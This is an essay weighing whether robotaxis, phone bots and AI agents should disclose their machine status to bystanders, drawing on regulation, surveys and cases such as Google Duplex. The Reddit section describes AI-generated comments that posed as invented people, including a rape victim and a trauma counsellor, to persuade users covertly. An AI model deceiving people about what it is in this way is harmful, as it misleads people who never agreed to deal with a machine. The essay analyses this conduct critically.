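# Should Autonomous Agents Announce Their Machine Status to Bystanders?

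## What it means for a machine to announce itself, and to whom

Autonomous agents are machines that carry out tasks without a person directing each step. They include driverless taxis, delivery robots, telephone bots and AI agents, which are programs that browse, book, write email or buy things for someone. These machines work among people who had no part in the decision to use them. Engineers, lawmakers and website owners disagree about whether the machines should identify themselves to those people and, if so, what they should disclose.

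When a driverless car slows down at a crossing, a waiting pedestrian has no driver to make eye contact with, but can usually work out what is going on by looking through the windscreen. When software phones a restaurant and asks for a table in a pleasant voice, the host may never find out that the caller was a machine. When a customer's AI agent, working from a one-line instruction, compares two kettles on a shop's website and buys one, the shop's staff see nothing unless they check the server records, and even those may not settle whether the visitor was a machine.

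The pedestrian, the host and the shop's staff are *bystanders*, people who meet an autonomous agent without having instructed it or chosen to use it. The passenger in the car, the diner who wanted the table and the customer who wanted the kettle are *users*. Users know they are dealing with a machine because they opened an app and asked for one, whereas bystanders can learn about the machine only during the encounter. People switch roles easily. For example, a robotaxi passenger who steps out onto the kerb is a pedestrian again. A very common borderline case is someone who phones their bank and gets a bot. They chose to call the bank but not to use a bot, so they are a bystander under this definition.

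### Five things an announcement can carry

An announcement can convey at least five different facts, and a signal that conveys one need not convey the others, but arguments about disclosure often treat it as a single thing.

1. *Machine status* is the fact that a machine, and not a person, is controlling the vehicle, the conversation or the account at that moment.
2. *Whether the automation is on now* is the same fact as machine status for a phone bot that never hands over to a human. For a car that a person can also drive, it needs a signal of its own. A fixed mark on the bodywork shows only that the car is able to drive itself, and it takes something that switches on and off with the system to show whether it is doing so.
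3. *Intent* is what the machine will do next, as in "I am stopping".
4. The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts: the diner, the kettle buyer, the taxi company.
5. A *traceable identity* is a number, name or signature by which someone can later establish which machine it was and who answers for it.

An ordinary licence plate conveys only the last of these. A display on a car's grille reading "stopping" conveys intent, but not whether a machine is driving, since a human driver could switch on the same display. The UN's Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety recommends that highly automated vehicles give their users and other road users "sufficient information about their status and intention", as quoted by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith in *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves*. The recommendation does not cover whom the car is working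 for.

It also matters who or what can detect the signal. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, distinguishes the interface inside a self-driving vehicle (dashboard icons, sounds, a vibrating steering wheel) from the external human-machine interface, or eHMI, which faces everyone else. An eHMI might be text on an outside display, a laser projection on the road, or a sound. People can see or hear all of these, but the usual signals on the web reach only other software. One is the user-agent string, a line of text a program sends to identify itself to a website, which can be false. Another is a signed agent identity, a cryptographic signature on the request that lets the site check which operator's agent sent it.

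A machine-readable signal can therefore work without any of the people involved learning that they are dealing with a machine. If a customer's agent signs its requests, the shop's server can identify the sender as an agent, but the employee who answers its follow-up question about delivery will know only if the shop passes this on. Licence plates have a milder version of the same problem, since anyone can read one but only someone with access to the register can use it to find a name.

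### Who is driving

For cars, machine status depends on a technical classification. SAE International, a standards body formerly called the Society of Automotive Engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 the car may issue warnings or brake in an emergency, but the person does all the sustained driving. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both, but the person is still the driver and must keep watching the road. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and the person may look away but must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system doesn't need a person to take over within its own conditions, and a Level 5 system would drive anywhere a person could. Levels 0 to 2 are classed as driver support, and a system at Levels 3 to 5 is called an *automated driving system*, or ADS.

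Whether a car is operating at Level 2 or Level 3 determines who is driving, but people on the pavement can hardly tell which it is, because both cars have someone in the front seat. Smith describes a police officer, pedestrian or cyclist who sees the occupant playing video games and wonders whether that person ought to be paying attention. The occupant urgently needs to in a Level 2 car, but may not need to while a Level 3 system is running.

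The law may also treat someone who is not driving as the driver. The Nevada DMV's *Adopted Regulation R084-11* (2012), among the first rules anywhere for self-driving cars, makes the person who switches the system on the driver for the purposes of traffic law, even if that person is not in the car. So an announcement that a machine is in control should not lead anyone to infer that no human is responsible.

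### Nevada's bulb and Google's phone call

The argument over an outside light also began in Nevada. While the state was drafting its rules in 2011, Smith recounts, people debated whether a car in automated mode should display a special external signal. Bruce Breslow, then director of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), called the signal the "Bresbulb".

The rules did not include the bulb. The Nevada DMV's *Agency Draft of Proposed Regulation R084-11* (October 2011) required a visual indicator inside the vehicle to show the driver that the automated mode was on. The regulation that took effect in March 2012 kept the interior indicator and did not list an exterior lamp among the things a certified car must have. It also provided for licence plates identifying the car as autonomous, which Scientific American's *Google Is My Pilot* describes as having the letters "AU" on a red background.

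Nevada thus told bystanders only that a car could drive itself. The person behind the wheel, who presumably needed the information least, was told whether it was doing so at that moment. Bystanders would not have learned much more by looking through the window, because a test car had to carry two people unless the DMV approved otherwise, with one seated where they could take full control. A Nevadan who pulled up beside a red plate in 2012 would therefore have seen what looked like a driver. The external light has since returned as the turquoise marker lamp, which Mercedes uses to show that its Level 3 system is running.

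A similar debate arose over phone calls in 2018. On 8 May, Leviathan and Matias (2018), in *Google Duplex*, announced a system that could carry out tasks over the phone through natural conversation, and presented it as an answer to the "stilted computerized voices" that people find frustrating. At its I/O conference, Google showed the system calling a business and making a booking with the person who answered, occasionally saying "umm". Android Police (2018) called the demonstration interesting and possibly unsettling, and thought the people it worried had a point.

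Others were harsher. According to a Verge article reproduced at thevergetoday.pages.dev, the technology critic Zeynep Tufekci called the demonstration "horrifying" and took the audience's applause as a sign that Silicon Valley had lost its way ethically. The same article quotes a promise Google's engineers made in their announcement, to be "clear about the intent of the call". That promise covers the call's purpose, but a restaurant host can know that the caller wants a table for four without knowing whether the caller is a person. Google and its critics were both talking about transparency, but they meant different items from the list.

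Google gave way quickly, at least on paper. In a statement that Speech Technology's *Google’s Duplex Lets a Bot Be Your Voice* reprints, the company said it was designing the feature with "disclosure built-in" and would make sure the system was "appropriately identified". By late June it had a new video in which, as Android Police reported, the call opens with "Hi. I'm the Google Assistant". That works if the listener knows what the Google Assistant is. (A first name would have been worse. Speech Technology points out that phone systems often open with something like "Hi, this is Julie", which is an identity claim of a sort, and a misleading one.)

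In November, the news site VentureBeat tried the service on a real restaurant. Another Verge article, copied at thevergetoday.pages.dev (2018), describes the recording. The voice said it was calling "to make a reservation for a client", that it was calling from Google, and that the call might be recorded. It never said it was automated. The restaurant learned that the caller had a principal, though not who, and that Google was behind the call, but it could still have assumed the caller was a human Google employee. This was one call from an early rollout, so it is weak evidence about Duplex in general. It does show that an accurate announcement can still omit that the caller is a machine, which was the fact at issue in the controversy.

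### How common the encounters have become

Nevada was regulating a handful of test cars. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, gave 15 million rides in 2025 and was operating in 15 American cities by October 2026. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) puts the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars and relays a report by the news outlet Semafor that the company wants five times as many within 14 months.

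Distance is a better proxy for bystander encounters than rides are. Rides count users, but pedestrians and other drivers meet the car whether or not anyone is in it. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the Californian regulator's data, which show that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, about 51,000 a day. Over the third quarter its cars covered 33.3 million miles there, 47.9% of them with no rider aboard. On those roughly 16 million miles, everyone the cars met was a bystander.

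Humans are still involved. In the same quarter, Waymo's remote staff helped a stopped car 161,824 times, or about four times per hundred rides. Helping a car from a distance is not necessarily driving it, but a label that reads only "driverless" obscures the difference.

The Chinese company Baidu had expanded its robotaxi service, Apollo Go, to 30 cities worldwide by October 2026, and the fleet drove about 34 million kilometres autonomously in the third quarter, according to iFeng's *李彦宏：自动驾驶安全性约为人类司机10倍* (2026). Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) notes that those cities are at different stages, from road testing to fully driverless service. A bystander who sees the company's branding on a car therefore can't assume that the driver's seat is empty.

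Personal AI agents are newer and much harder to count. OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, from 29 September 2026, launched a line of "always-on agents" that keep working on a user's errands, and on 2 December the company opened them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples of these errands. A dot could notice that a television has dropped $300 in price since the user bought it and, once the user approves, start a refund request with the store. It could also help rearrange shifts at a volunteer event or keep looking for leads for a small business. Each of these errands can reach someone who never signed up for a dot, such as a shop clerk, a volunteer whose shift has changed, or a stranger who gets a sales pitch. An agent's email can look like any other email, whereas a robotaxi's empty driver's seat shows that no one is driving.

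### Three positions

One camp holds that an autonomous agent should always make its machine status plain to the people it meets, and the computer scientist Toby Walsh has proposed making this a law. Another holds that a machine that behaves properly should not be labelled, because a label gives people a reason to treat it differently, and often worse. A third holds that the machine should signal its intent or ownership instead, because bystanders need to know what it will do next or who is responsible for it, and they can't learn either from being told that it is a machine.

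Much of the disagreement is about facts. If a label makes drivers and pedestrians more careful around an automated car, that supports labelling; if it makes them careless or aggressive, that counts against it. We should expect some people to exploit a machine they know will always yield, but researchers can measure how often people cut in front of it, block it or waste its time. Researchers can also measure how often phone bots lose a booking or sale by admitting what they are. Even so, a company may see those losses as a reason to keep quiet, while a regulator may see them as proof that the information mattered to people. Signals also have to stay accurate. A lamp that means "the computer is driving" is of little use once carmakers fit the same colour to cars that cannot drive themselves.

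The remaining disputes are about when agents must disclose that they are machines. Lawmakers have to choose between requiring disclosure everywhere and requiring it only where a person would otherwise be misled. On the web, it is not even settled whether agents must identify themselves to the sites they visit. A customer who walks into a shop does not have to explain who sent them, and Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been fighting in court over whether the same applies to a customer's software.

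## The case for a general duty to announce

In *Turing's Red Flag*, Walsh (2015) argues that the public has a right to be warned about a new technology until society has adjusted to it. He wants a law for machines that act on their own, similar to Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required a person carrying a red flag to walk in front of every motor vehicle. Critics of regulation still cite that act, and Walsh concedes that it held vehicles back more than safety required, which benefited the railways, but he thinks the idea behind it was right.

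He calls it the Turing Red Flag law, after Alan Turing, the mathematician who proposed a test of whether a computer can pass for a person in conversation. He only summarises the law, leaving lawyers to draft it. Designers should build an autonomous system so that people are unlikely to mistake it for anything else, and the system "should identify itself at the start of any interaction with another agent". He compares the design requirement to a 2004 Californian law against displaying toy guns in public unless they are clear or brightly coloured, so that police officers don't take them for real ones. The duty to identify also applies between machines, so a car dealer's bot may not pose as a human salesman when it negotiates with your bot.

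Phone bots show why he asks for both. Suppose a bot says at the start of a call that it is a machine, then sighs and says "umm" for the rest of the call. It has identified itself, but its designers have arguably still built it to pass for a person.

Walsh suggests that autonomous cars carry distinctive plates, or a magenta light that flashes only while the car is driving itself. He complains that AB 511, the Nevada statute that first permitted autonomous vehicles, does not address identifying them to other road users. He is right about the statute, but the state's DMV then provided for the red plates in its regulation. He would also apply the law to online poker bots and to assistants like Apple's Siri, which in 2015 answered his question about whether it was a computer with a joke. He leaves computer-written match reports as a grey area. He accepts that society may repeal the law once AI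 is ordinary, as Parliament dropped the red flag requirement in 1896.

In a 2023 essay in The Atlantic, excerpted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett called "counterfeit people" the "most dangerous artifacts in human history" and wanted the law to forbid both making them and passing them on. He compared them to counterfeit money. A forged banknote cheats whoever ends up holding it and makes everyone more suspicious of real ones. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, calls the essay "alarmist", but a duty to announce requires only the more modest claim that undetected fakes make people trust each other less.

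Law professor Frank Pasquale has proposed four "new laws of robotics", two of which bear on bystanders. As listed in Issues in Science and Technology's *Humanizing Automation*, these are that robots and AI systems should not counterfeit humanity and should always indicate who created, controls and owns them. The Jakarta Post's *New laws of robotics needed to tackle AI* (2019) reports that he used Duplex as his example of counterfeiting. In an interview with Commonweal, he also worried about armies of fake accounts that simulate a groundswell of enthusiasm or rage. Such accounts can mislead even people who never exchange a word with a bot, because they take the size of the crowd as evidence of what others think.

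### Deception, and an experiment on Reddit

The argument from deception runs roughly like this:

1. People who get a phone call or a reply on a forum assume that a human is behind it, unless something suggests otherwise.
2. The operator of the machine knows they assume this and could correct them cheaply.
3. Someone who knowingly leaves another person with a false belief, and gains by it, deceives that person.
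4. Deceiving people is wrong unless there is a good reason for it.

Operators should therefore announce to bystanders that their agents are machines. A similar worry about impersonation and deception motivates Article 50 of the EU's AI Act.

The most obvious objection is that silence is not always deception. Nobody owes strangers every fact about themselves, and a company that sends automated reminders hasn't tricked anyone by not saying how it produced them. Silence deceives only when the missing fact would matter to the other person. Defenders of the duty can reply that machine status often does matter, and that simulating a human voice goes well beyond silence. I find that convincing for Duplex, but less so for a call that only asks when a shop closes. Walsh himself allows that a machine posing as human might do some good in interactive fiction or, more controversially, as a companion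 for the elderly. People will also be less likely to assume a caller is human as machine callers become common, so silence will mislead fewer of them.

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran something close to a real-life test. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) recounts that between November 2024 and March 2025 they used dozens of accounts to post AI-written replies on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. They posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, and measured success in "deltas", the symbol a poster awards to someone who has shifted their view. Some accounts used invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according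 to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

The forum bans undisclosed AI content. The researchers told its moderators about the experiment only afterwards, and argued that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The moderators replied that they would have refused permission. Reddit's chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company prepared legal demands. According to the university, as reported in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, its ethics committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but could not enforce them. The researchers decided not to publish.

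One finding in their draft does help the argument. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* quotes the draft as saying that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". Some readers may have had suspicions and kept quiet, but on this evidence we can't expect bystanders to spot machines themselves. Reddit's spam filters did better, eventually hiding 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*.

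The case is a messy test of a general duty, though, because the researchers did several objectionable things at once. They lied about who the commenters were, broke a forum rule, and experimented on people without their consent. Even without the invented lives, the deception argument still works on r/changemyview, where the rule entitled members to believe they were arguing with humans, but it is weaker on a site that has no such rule.

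A label would have prevented the worst of the deception, since a labelled bot can't pass itself off as a rape victim, but the members would still have been studied without volunteering. The moderators did not object to an earlier OpenAI study, which used an offline archive of the forum and so involved no live bystanders.

A law that applied only to "autonomous" systems might have missed the Zurich accounts because, according to Willison, human researchers reviewed the comments before posting them.

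### Knowing what to expect on the road

Drivers, cyclists and pedestrians constantly guess what the others will do. They base those guesses partly on assumptions about the driver, some of which are wrong when the driver is a machine. If they can't tell from a car's movements whether a person or a machine is driving, a visible mark should improve their guesses. This is the calibration argument, and unlike the argument from deception, it doesn't require anyone to have done anything wrong.

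There is decent evidence that people can't tell whether a car is driving itself. *Turing in the Driver's Seat* describes an online survey in which people judged video clips of lane changes. Across more than 34,000 responses, automated and manual lane changes were virtually indistinguishable from behind, and the researchers concluded that a car in automated mode should display the fact on all sides. One could just as well conclude that no display is needed, because if the two look the same, the driver behind may have no use for the information.

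Supporters of a general duty have to answer that lane changes are routine, and that differences appear where road users normally negotiate. ADAC, the German motoring association, makes this case in a position paper of July 2025. It expects automated cars to drive very defensively, but is concerned about situations that people usually settle by eye contact and gestures, such as busy turns, narrow stretches of road, breakdowns and accident scenes. An automated car may respond inadequately to a gesture, or not at all. Someone in the driver's seat may even wave back, but that person is a passenger, and the wave has no effect on what the car does.

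ADAC (2025) recommends that cars in automated mode carry one or more marker lamps visible from all sides. The lamps should have a uniform colour and shape, sit well away from the indicators and brake lights, and not dazzle anyone. Uniformity would also stop manufacturers from using the lamp for branding. The paper includes no measurements of how people respond to such a lamp, but its central argument is hard to fault. A pedestrian who doesn't know that the car is driving itself may step into the road because the person behind the wheel waved, even though that person is only a passenger.

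Walsh's examples are more mixed. He thinks a driver who knows that the car ahead is automated can expect it to stop when the light changes, wait its turn at a four-way junction and slow down at an unfamiliar diversion. He adds that in fog the driver need not leave a larger gap behind it, because its radar can detect whether the road is clear. Drivers who followed that advice would give up a safety margin because of a lamp that shows only that a computer is driving, not how good the computer or its radar is. A mark can therefore also lead people to misjudge how far to trust a machine, and experiments are needed to find out whether it makes them more or less careful in practice.

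People also have to notice the signal and know what it means. *Autonomous Vehicle Visual Signals for Pedestrians* (2020) reports a questionnaire in which only 12.5% of pedestrians thought the visual signals on an automated vehicle were noticeable, and none knew what they meant. The paper proposes standard signals and public education, which supports a uniform legal requirement over letting each company invent its own signals.

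### Consent to an experiment

Self-driving cars "are not born smart", as Stilgoe, in *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*, puts it. Their algorithms go on learning as the technology develops, and much of that learning takes place among the public. The consent argument builds on this:

1. A company that tests unfinished driving software on a public road is running an experiment there.
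2. The experiment puts other road users at some risk and uses their behaviour as data.
3. People should not be subjects of an experiment without agreeing to it.
4. Nobody can agree to something they don't know about.

The mapping company HERE (2022) lists informed consent among the advantages of labelling test vehicles. But the premises support only the conclusion that a label is necessary for consent. A label isn't enough, because by the time a cyclist sees it, the cyclist is already in the trial and can refuse only by getting off the road.

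A defender can drop the demand for individual consent and ask only for fair notice. Walsh compares this to learner drivers, whom we expect to display a plate even though nobody consents to meeting them. Consent might also be collective. The UK government's *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022), a policy paper by its advisory Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, recommends that companies engage with local communities before a trial and let the results shape its times, places and maximum speeds. This engagement could give residents some power to object, unlike the clear labels the paper also recommends, or the signals it recommends for showing the current mode on cars that a person can also drive.

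The argument also fades as testing ends. A company can say that its approved commercial service is no longer an experiment, and then the case for a label has to come from somewhere else. (The same policy paper anticipates some gaming of this line, and asks for renewed safety assessments when a "trial" starts to carry customers or drops its safety driver.)

### Finding someone to hold responsible

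HERE retells the story of a police officer in San Francisco who stopped a Cruise robotaxi that appeared to have no headlights on one night. The officer walked up to the car and exclaimed, "Ain't nobody in it!" It then pulled away across the junction.

After a collision or an offence, people normally turn first to the driver. In an automated car, the driver's seat may be empty, or the person in it may have had no part in the driving. The accountability argument is that people therefore need a visible sign that they should look to a company, or they will blame the wrong person or nobody. Pasquale's rule that machines must indicate their owners and controllers is the fullest version of this idea. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) similarly proposes that every autonomous robot have a registered legal custodian, on the model of vehicle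 registration.

But a marker lamp doesn't identify anyone, and cars already have number plates that lead to an owner. For accountability alone, a traceable identity would be enough, and announcing machine status would add fairly little beyond helping people know what to ask for. A cyclist who knows that software was driving can demand the vehicle's data instead of arguing with a passenger. The accountability gap is much wider for phone bots and AI agents, because they have no equivalent of a number plate.

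Announcing might even shift blame in the wrong direction. HERE's list of disadvantages includes that a label could imply that other drivers, not the manufacturer, are responsible. The manufacturer's lawyer could argue that a cyclist who saw the vehicle's identifying lamp should have kept clear. Lawmakers could rule that defence out, but they would have to do so expressly.

### What the public wants

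*Driverless Futures?* (Tennant, Stares and colleagues, 2022) reports that 86% of 4,860 people surveyed in Britain in late 2021 agreed that "it must be clear" to other road users when a vehicle is driving itself. HERE gives the figure as 87%, with 4% disagreeing. In a parallel American survey of 1,890 people, 78% agreed.

In a companion report under the same title, Tennant and colleagues put the statement to 80 "experts", most of them involved in developing the technology. Only 46% agreed, and HERE reports that almost a third were opposed. The report on the public survey puts the share of experts who rejected the statement at 61%, which can't be right if 46% accepted it. The experts were a convenience sample, nearly 90% male, with 32 of the 80 recruited through Reddit forums, so the contrast with the public is more informative than the exact percentages.

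The public survey is good evidence that people care whether a machine is driving, which the deception argument depends on. It is much weaker evidence for any particular law. The statement mentioned no drawbacks, and "clear" could mean a lamp, a plate or an odd-looking car. Respondents agreed just as readily with other demands for openness. For example, 91% thought that companies must be able to explain their vehicles' actions. The respondents also came from a commercial survey panel, and few Britons had probably encountered a driverless car by 2021.

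The share is lower when people are asked whether they are worried rather than whether they agree in principle. AutoInc.'s *Drivers should know if they are sharing the road* describes a survey by AAA, the American motoring club, in which 50% of respondents were concerned that drivers would not know whether a nearby vehicle was self-driving. *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024) covers 37 cyclists who had taken part in an experiment with automated vehicles. Most wanted a way to distinguish automated vehicles from others, but a smaller group saw no need because they trusted the system, feared distraction or preferred to treat all vehicles alike.

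Stilgoe, who worked on the British surveys and advised on the government's policy paper, suggests why experts and the public disagree. An engineer may think that only the car's behaviour matters, he wrote in a passage that HERE quotes, but "others will want to know who or what is in control." A survey can't settle who is right about safety. But the British respondents did foresee a problem with getting what they asked for, since they tended to expect human drivers to take advantage of self-driving cars that drove cautiously.

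## The case for leaving machines unmarked

Volvo also expected human drivers to take advantage of cautious self-driving cars, and it planned to protect its own by leaving them unmarked. In April 2016, it announced that it would test up to 100 self-driving cars on London roads in 2018 (Volvo Cars, 2016). That October its senior technical leader, Erik Coelingh, told The Observer that they would look like any other Volvo. Hsu quotes his reason in *Volvo Fears Human Drivers Will Bully Driverless Cars*: "I'm pretty sure that people will challenge them if they are marked". He thought drivers would brake hard in front of the cars or put themselves in the way.

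He was less sure than that sounds. In IBTimes UK's *Autonomous Volvos will look like normal cars to prevent bullying*, he says it would be scientifically interesting to mark only some of the cars and see whether people reacted differently. Volvo chose to leave them all unmarked "just to be on the safe side", so it couldn't make the comparison that could have shown whether he was right.

The trial then shrank. ETSC's *Volvo dials down the hype on automated driving trial* (2018), from a European road safety group, reports that Volvo's wider project, Drive Me, had gone from 100 self-driving cars to 100 people over four years. Only two families had joined by January 2018, and they were testing driver-assistance features already on sale. Automotive News Europe's *Volvo's Drive Me takes detour on road to full autonomy* (2017) reported that the project would still reach London "later", but there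 is no sign that it did. The families' cars were at Level 2, so a human was driving and Volvo had no machine status to hide.

### A car like any other

Even without the risk of bullying, there is a case for unmarked cars. Traffic rules are mostly the same whoever is driving. Drivers don't have to tell the driver behind that they are tired or new to the city, and everyone owes them the same care either way. An automated car that can't manage without special treatment isn't ready for public roads. On a car that can, a label gives people no information they need and, as HERE points out, may distract them.

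People can oppose labelling machines out of consideration for the public. Someone who thinks a self-driving car should do all the adapting has little reason to want it labelled. In the expert survey by Tennant and colleagues, 76% opposed the idea that pedestrians should have to adapt to self-driving vehicles, compared with 56% of the British public and 43% of Americans.

The argument depends on automated cars behaving like human-driven ones wherever a difference would matter to others. The video experiment supports this for lane changes. But in its policy paper, the UK government expects the cars to drive differently at times and says they should count as "a new class of road user" in mixed traffic. The experts split fairly evenly on whether the cars would cope well with the different ways pedestrians cross the road.

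Defenders of labels can also argue that a vehicle may be ready for the road and still need a label. Long lorries are roadworthy but carry plates that warn other drivers of their length. An automated car could likewise be safe but stop where the driver behind doesn't expect it to.

Bullying strengthens the case for leaving cars unmarked if people really do treat recognisable machines worse. Yvkoff (2016), in *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*, explains how anonymity would help. A pedestrian who can't tell whether a human is driving waits, because a human might not stop. This protects automated cars only while plenty of other cars have human drivers. Once nearly every car drives itself, pedestrians can assume that the next one will yield. Anonymity is also impossible for a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat, so the cars that benefit are mainly those with somebody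 in the front.

Leaving out the label also doesn't stop people from guessing. They might take a bulky sensor on the roof as a sign that the car drives itself. Volvo's EX90 and ES90 models came with a roof-mounted lidar, a sensor that measures distance with light, but the software to use it never arrived, and Volvo confirmed in July 2026 that it never would (Electrek, 2026). Anyone who took the sensor as a sign of self-driving was wrong, and a standard lamp would have given them a more reliable sign.

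### Who has to make allowances

Another reason to leave cars unmarked is that a label could shift blame onto the people who see it. The UK government paper compares a label with the lights and siren on an emergency vehicle and the L-plates on a learner's car, which other road users are supposed to understand and adapt to. It warns that if the public had to make similar allowances for automated cars, people could see this as "an abdication of AV developers' responsibility". It raises the same concern about displays that tell pedestrians when it is safe to cross, because companies might use them to excuse unsafe practices.

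This argument depends on whether courts, insurers or the public would treat the label as an instruction to keep clear. British lawmakers still have time to rule that out, since detailed rules for self-driving vehicles are due from the second half of 2027, according to Business Car.

Bystanders can still be blamed when self-driving cars are unmarked. The policy paper mentions low-speed crashes in which human drivers took the blame for hitting self-driving vehicles. It assumes, without citing an investigation, that the drivers' uncertainty about the vehicles' "ultra-cautious manoeuvres" contributed. If so, a label might have prevented some of those crashes. The paper considers the risk of shifting blame but still recommends labels, on the grounds that the new vehicles will change everyone's responsibilities in any case and that it is better to make this change deliberately.

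### Keeping the test realistic

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads want to know how the cars cope with ordinary traffic. If people give a marked car extra room, or cut in front of it for fun, the company learns how people treat marked cars, and its software may learn to drive in ways that don't suit normal traffic. This argument holds only if people change their behaviour when they see the mark and the finished product will be unmarked.

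If the law will eventually require a lamp, a trial without lamps is unrealistic, because other road users will behave differently around the cars once they go on sale. A developer who doesn't know what the law will require should test with and without lamps, as Coelingh suggested, though Volvo decided not to.

A company that makes this argument also concedes that people would act differently if they knew a car was self-driving, which is a good reason to think the information matters to them. The data stay undistorted only because other drivers don't know they are supplying them. General publicity may not solve this, since only 35% of American drivers in the AAA survey that AutoInc. describes knew that some states allow self-driving test vehicles on public roads. A developer could compromise by advertising a trial locally and leaving the individual cars unmarked, so that residents had notice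 and could object but would have no particular car to target.

### Anonymous speakers and harmless bots

Online, the case against labels is mostly about freedom of speech. In 2018 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American non-profit that defends digital civil liberties, opposed a Californian bill, SB 1001, on these grounds. As drafted, the bill made it unlawful to use any bot to communicate with people online without disclosing that it was one. In a letter of 21 May to the bill's author, EFF (2018) argued that bots often carry the speech of real people, "processed through a computer program". Its examples included an account that tweets poetry and a satirical bot that mocks people who can't resist an argument. For some artists, the audience's doubt about whether a human is behind the account is the point of the work, and a compulsory label would destroy it.

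Enforcing a labelling rule could threaten anonymity, even though a label doesn't reveal anyone's name and EFF later acknowledged that labelling an account as a bot "does not pierce anonymity". Under the original bill, platforms would have had 72 hours to decide whether to label or remove an account after users reported it as a suspected bot. They would have had to guess from clues such as IP addresses, mouse movements and keystroke timing. Those clues can mislead when someone hides their location with a VPN or the Tor network, or dictates instead of typing. A person wrongly labelled as a bot might have had to prove their identity to the platform to get the label removed, which could be worse for an anonymous dissident than keeping the label.

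EFF also pointed to "centaurs", accounts that a human and a machine run together, which no test for humanity can sort neatly.

The premise is that somebody has to inspect accounts to enforce the rule. A law can avoid some of this by making whoever runs the bot responsible for disclosure and leaving enforcement to public prosecutors. California's legislature considered such a bill, AB 410, in 2025. The analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes amendments that make the people who develop and deploy bots liable and let the attorney general and local prosecutors bring cases. That removes the 72-hour guess, but a prosecutor would still have to find out who was behind a suspicious account, and sometimes it would be an ordinary person.

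Better chatbots have strengthened both sides of this dispute. The committee cites a study of 1,000 people in which most could not tell a bot's social media posts from a human's. More convincing bots mislead more people, which is a reason to label them, but they also make labels harder to enforce without checking everybody's identity.

The committee also questioned whether bots still express what their makers want to say. A programmer who writes every answer in advance is speaking through the program, but nobody chooses the exact words of a generative model. The committee quoted the law professor Cass Sunstein's remark that "a toaster does not have First Amendment rights", and added that a disclosure rule would not restrict what a bot can discuss. It accepted that a bot tuned closely to one person's message might still involve that person's rights. *Everything Is Not Terminator*, a 2018 article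 in favour of a bot law, goes further and argues that the First Amendment does protect AI speech.

In a blog post from the same month, EFF said it was "not opposed to bot labeling per se" and that a label might make sense for Google's phone assistant. It wanted lawmakers to explain why a bot speaking matters in a given setting, and it denied that mistaking a bot for a human is by itself a harm that justifies compelled speech. Under the deception argument, that mistake is a wrong in its own right, at least when the operator gains by it. One can accept both positions, because many wrongs are not illegal.

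The bill that passed covered only bots used deceptively to sell things or influence votes, and dropped the 72-hour rule. But narrow laws also raise problems. The law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Stanford CIS's *A California law now means chatbots have to disclose they're not human*, asked how anyone would decide what counts as commercial or political, and whether the uncertainty would deter people from running bots at all.

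### People who act through a machine

Someone who stutters might have an AI agent phone the dentist. *Cripping AI* (2026) notes that people who stutter may feel less comfortable stuttering openly in front of listeners who have no experience of it. They have reason to worry about how others will react. *Unheard in the Digital Age* (2026) cites research on discrimination against people who stutter and its link to their quality of life. Other people may have similar reasons to use an assistant. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites a study of an AI email-writing tool for adults with dyslexia, and another on how autistic workers might use language models for help with communication. A recent immigrant might want an agent to make calls in a language they barely speak.

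If an AI agent calling for a disabled patient has to open by saying that it is a machine, the receptionist may hang up or wonder why the patient didn't call themselves. The patient can then either accept worse service or explain a disability they would rather keep private. This objection assumes that people treat announced machines worse and speculate about why someone is using one. Both assumptions are plausible, but researchers do not seem to have tested either for disabled people who rely on AI agents.

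The usual reply is that a label shows that someone is using an agent, but not why. As more people hand their phone calls to agents because they are busy, those they call will be able to infer less about any one of them from the announcement. Exempting disabled users would probably make matters worse, since they might have to prove a disability to qualify.

A better test is who chooses the words. Someone who types sentences for a speech synthesiser to read aloud controls the conversation, so there is no machine status to announce. An agent that decides for itself how to answer the receptionist is different. People make similar distinctions about writing. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) found that readers and writers judge the need for disclosure by how AI contributed, including how much effort the writer made and how much of the AI's output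 went straight into the text. It concludes that a yes-or-no label isn't enough.

AB 410 made roughly this distinction, since its amendments exempted bots with some human oversight. The exemption would cover many people who approve each message before their assistant sends it. It might also have covered the Zurich accounts on Reddit.

A label can help disabled bystanders. *Cripping AI* reports that speech software often has great difficulty understanding people who stutter. A caller who knows the voice on the line is a machine can guess why it keeps misunderstanding them and ask for a human.

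### Keeping quiet and lying

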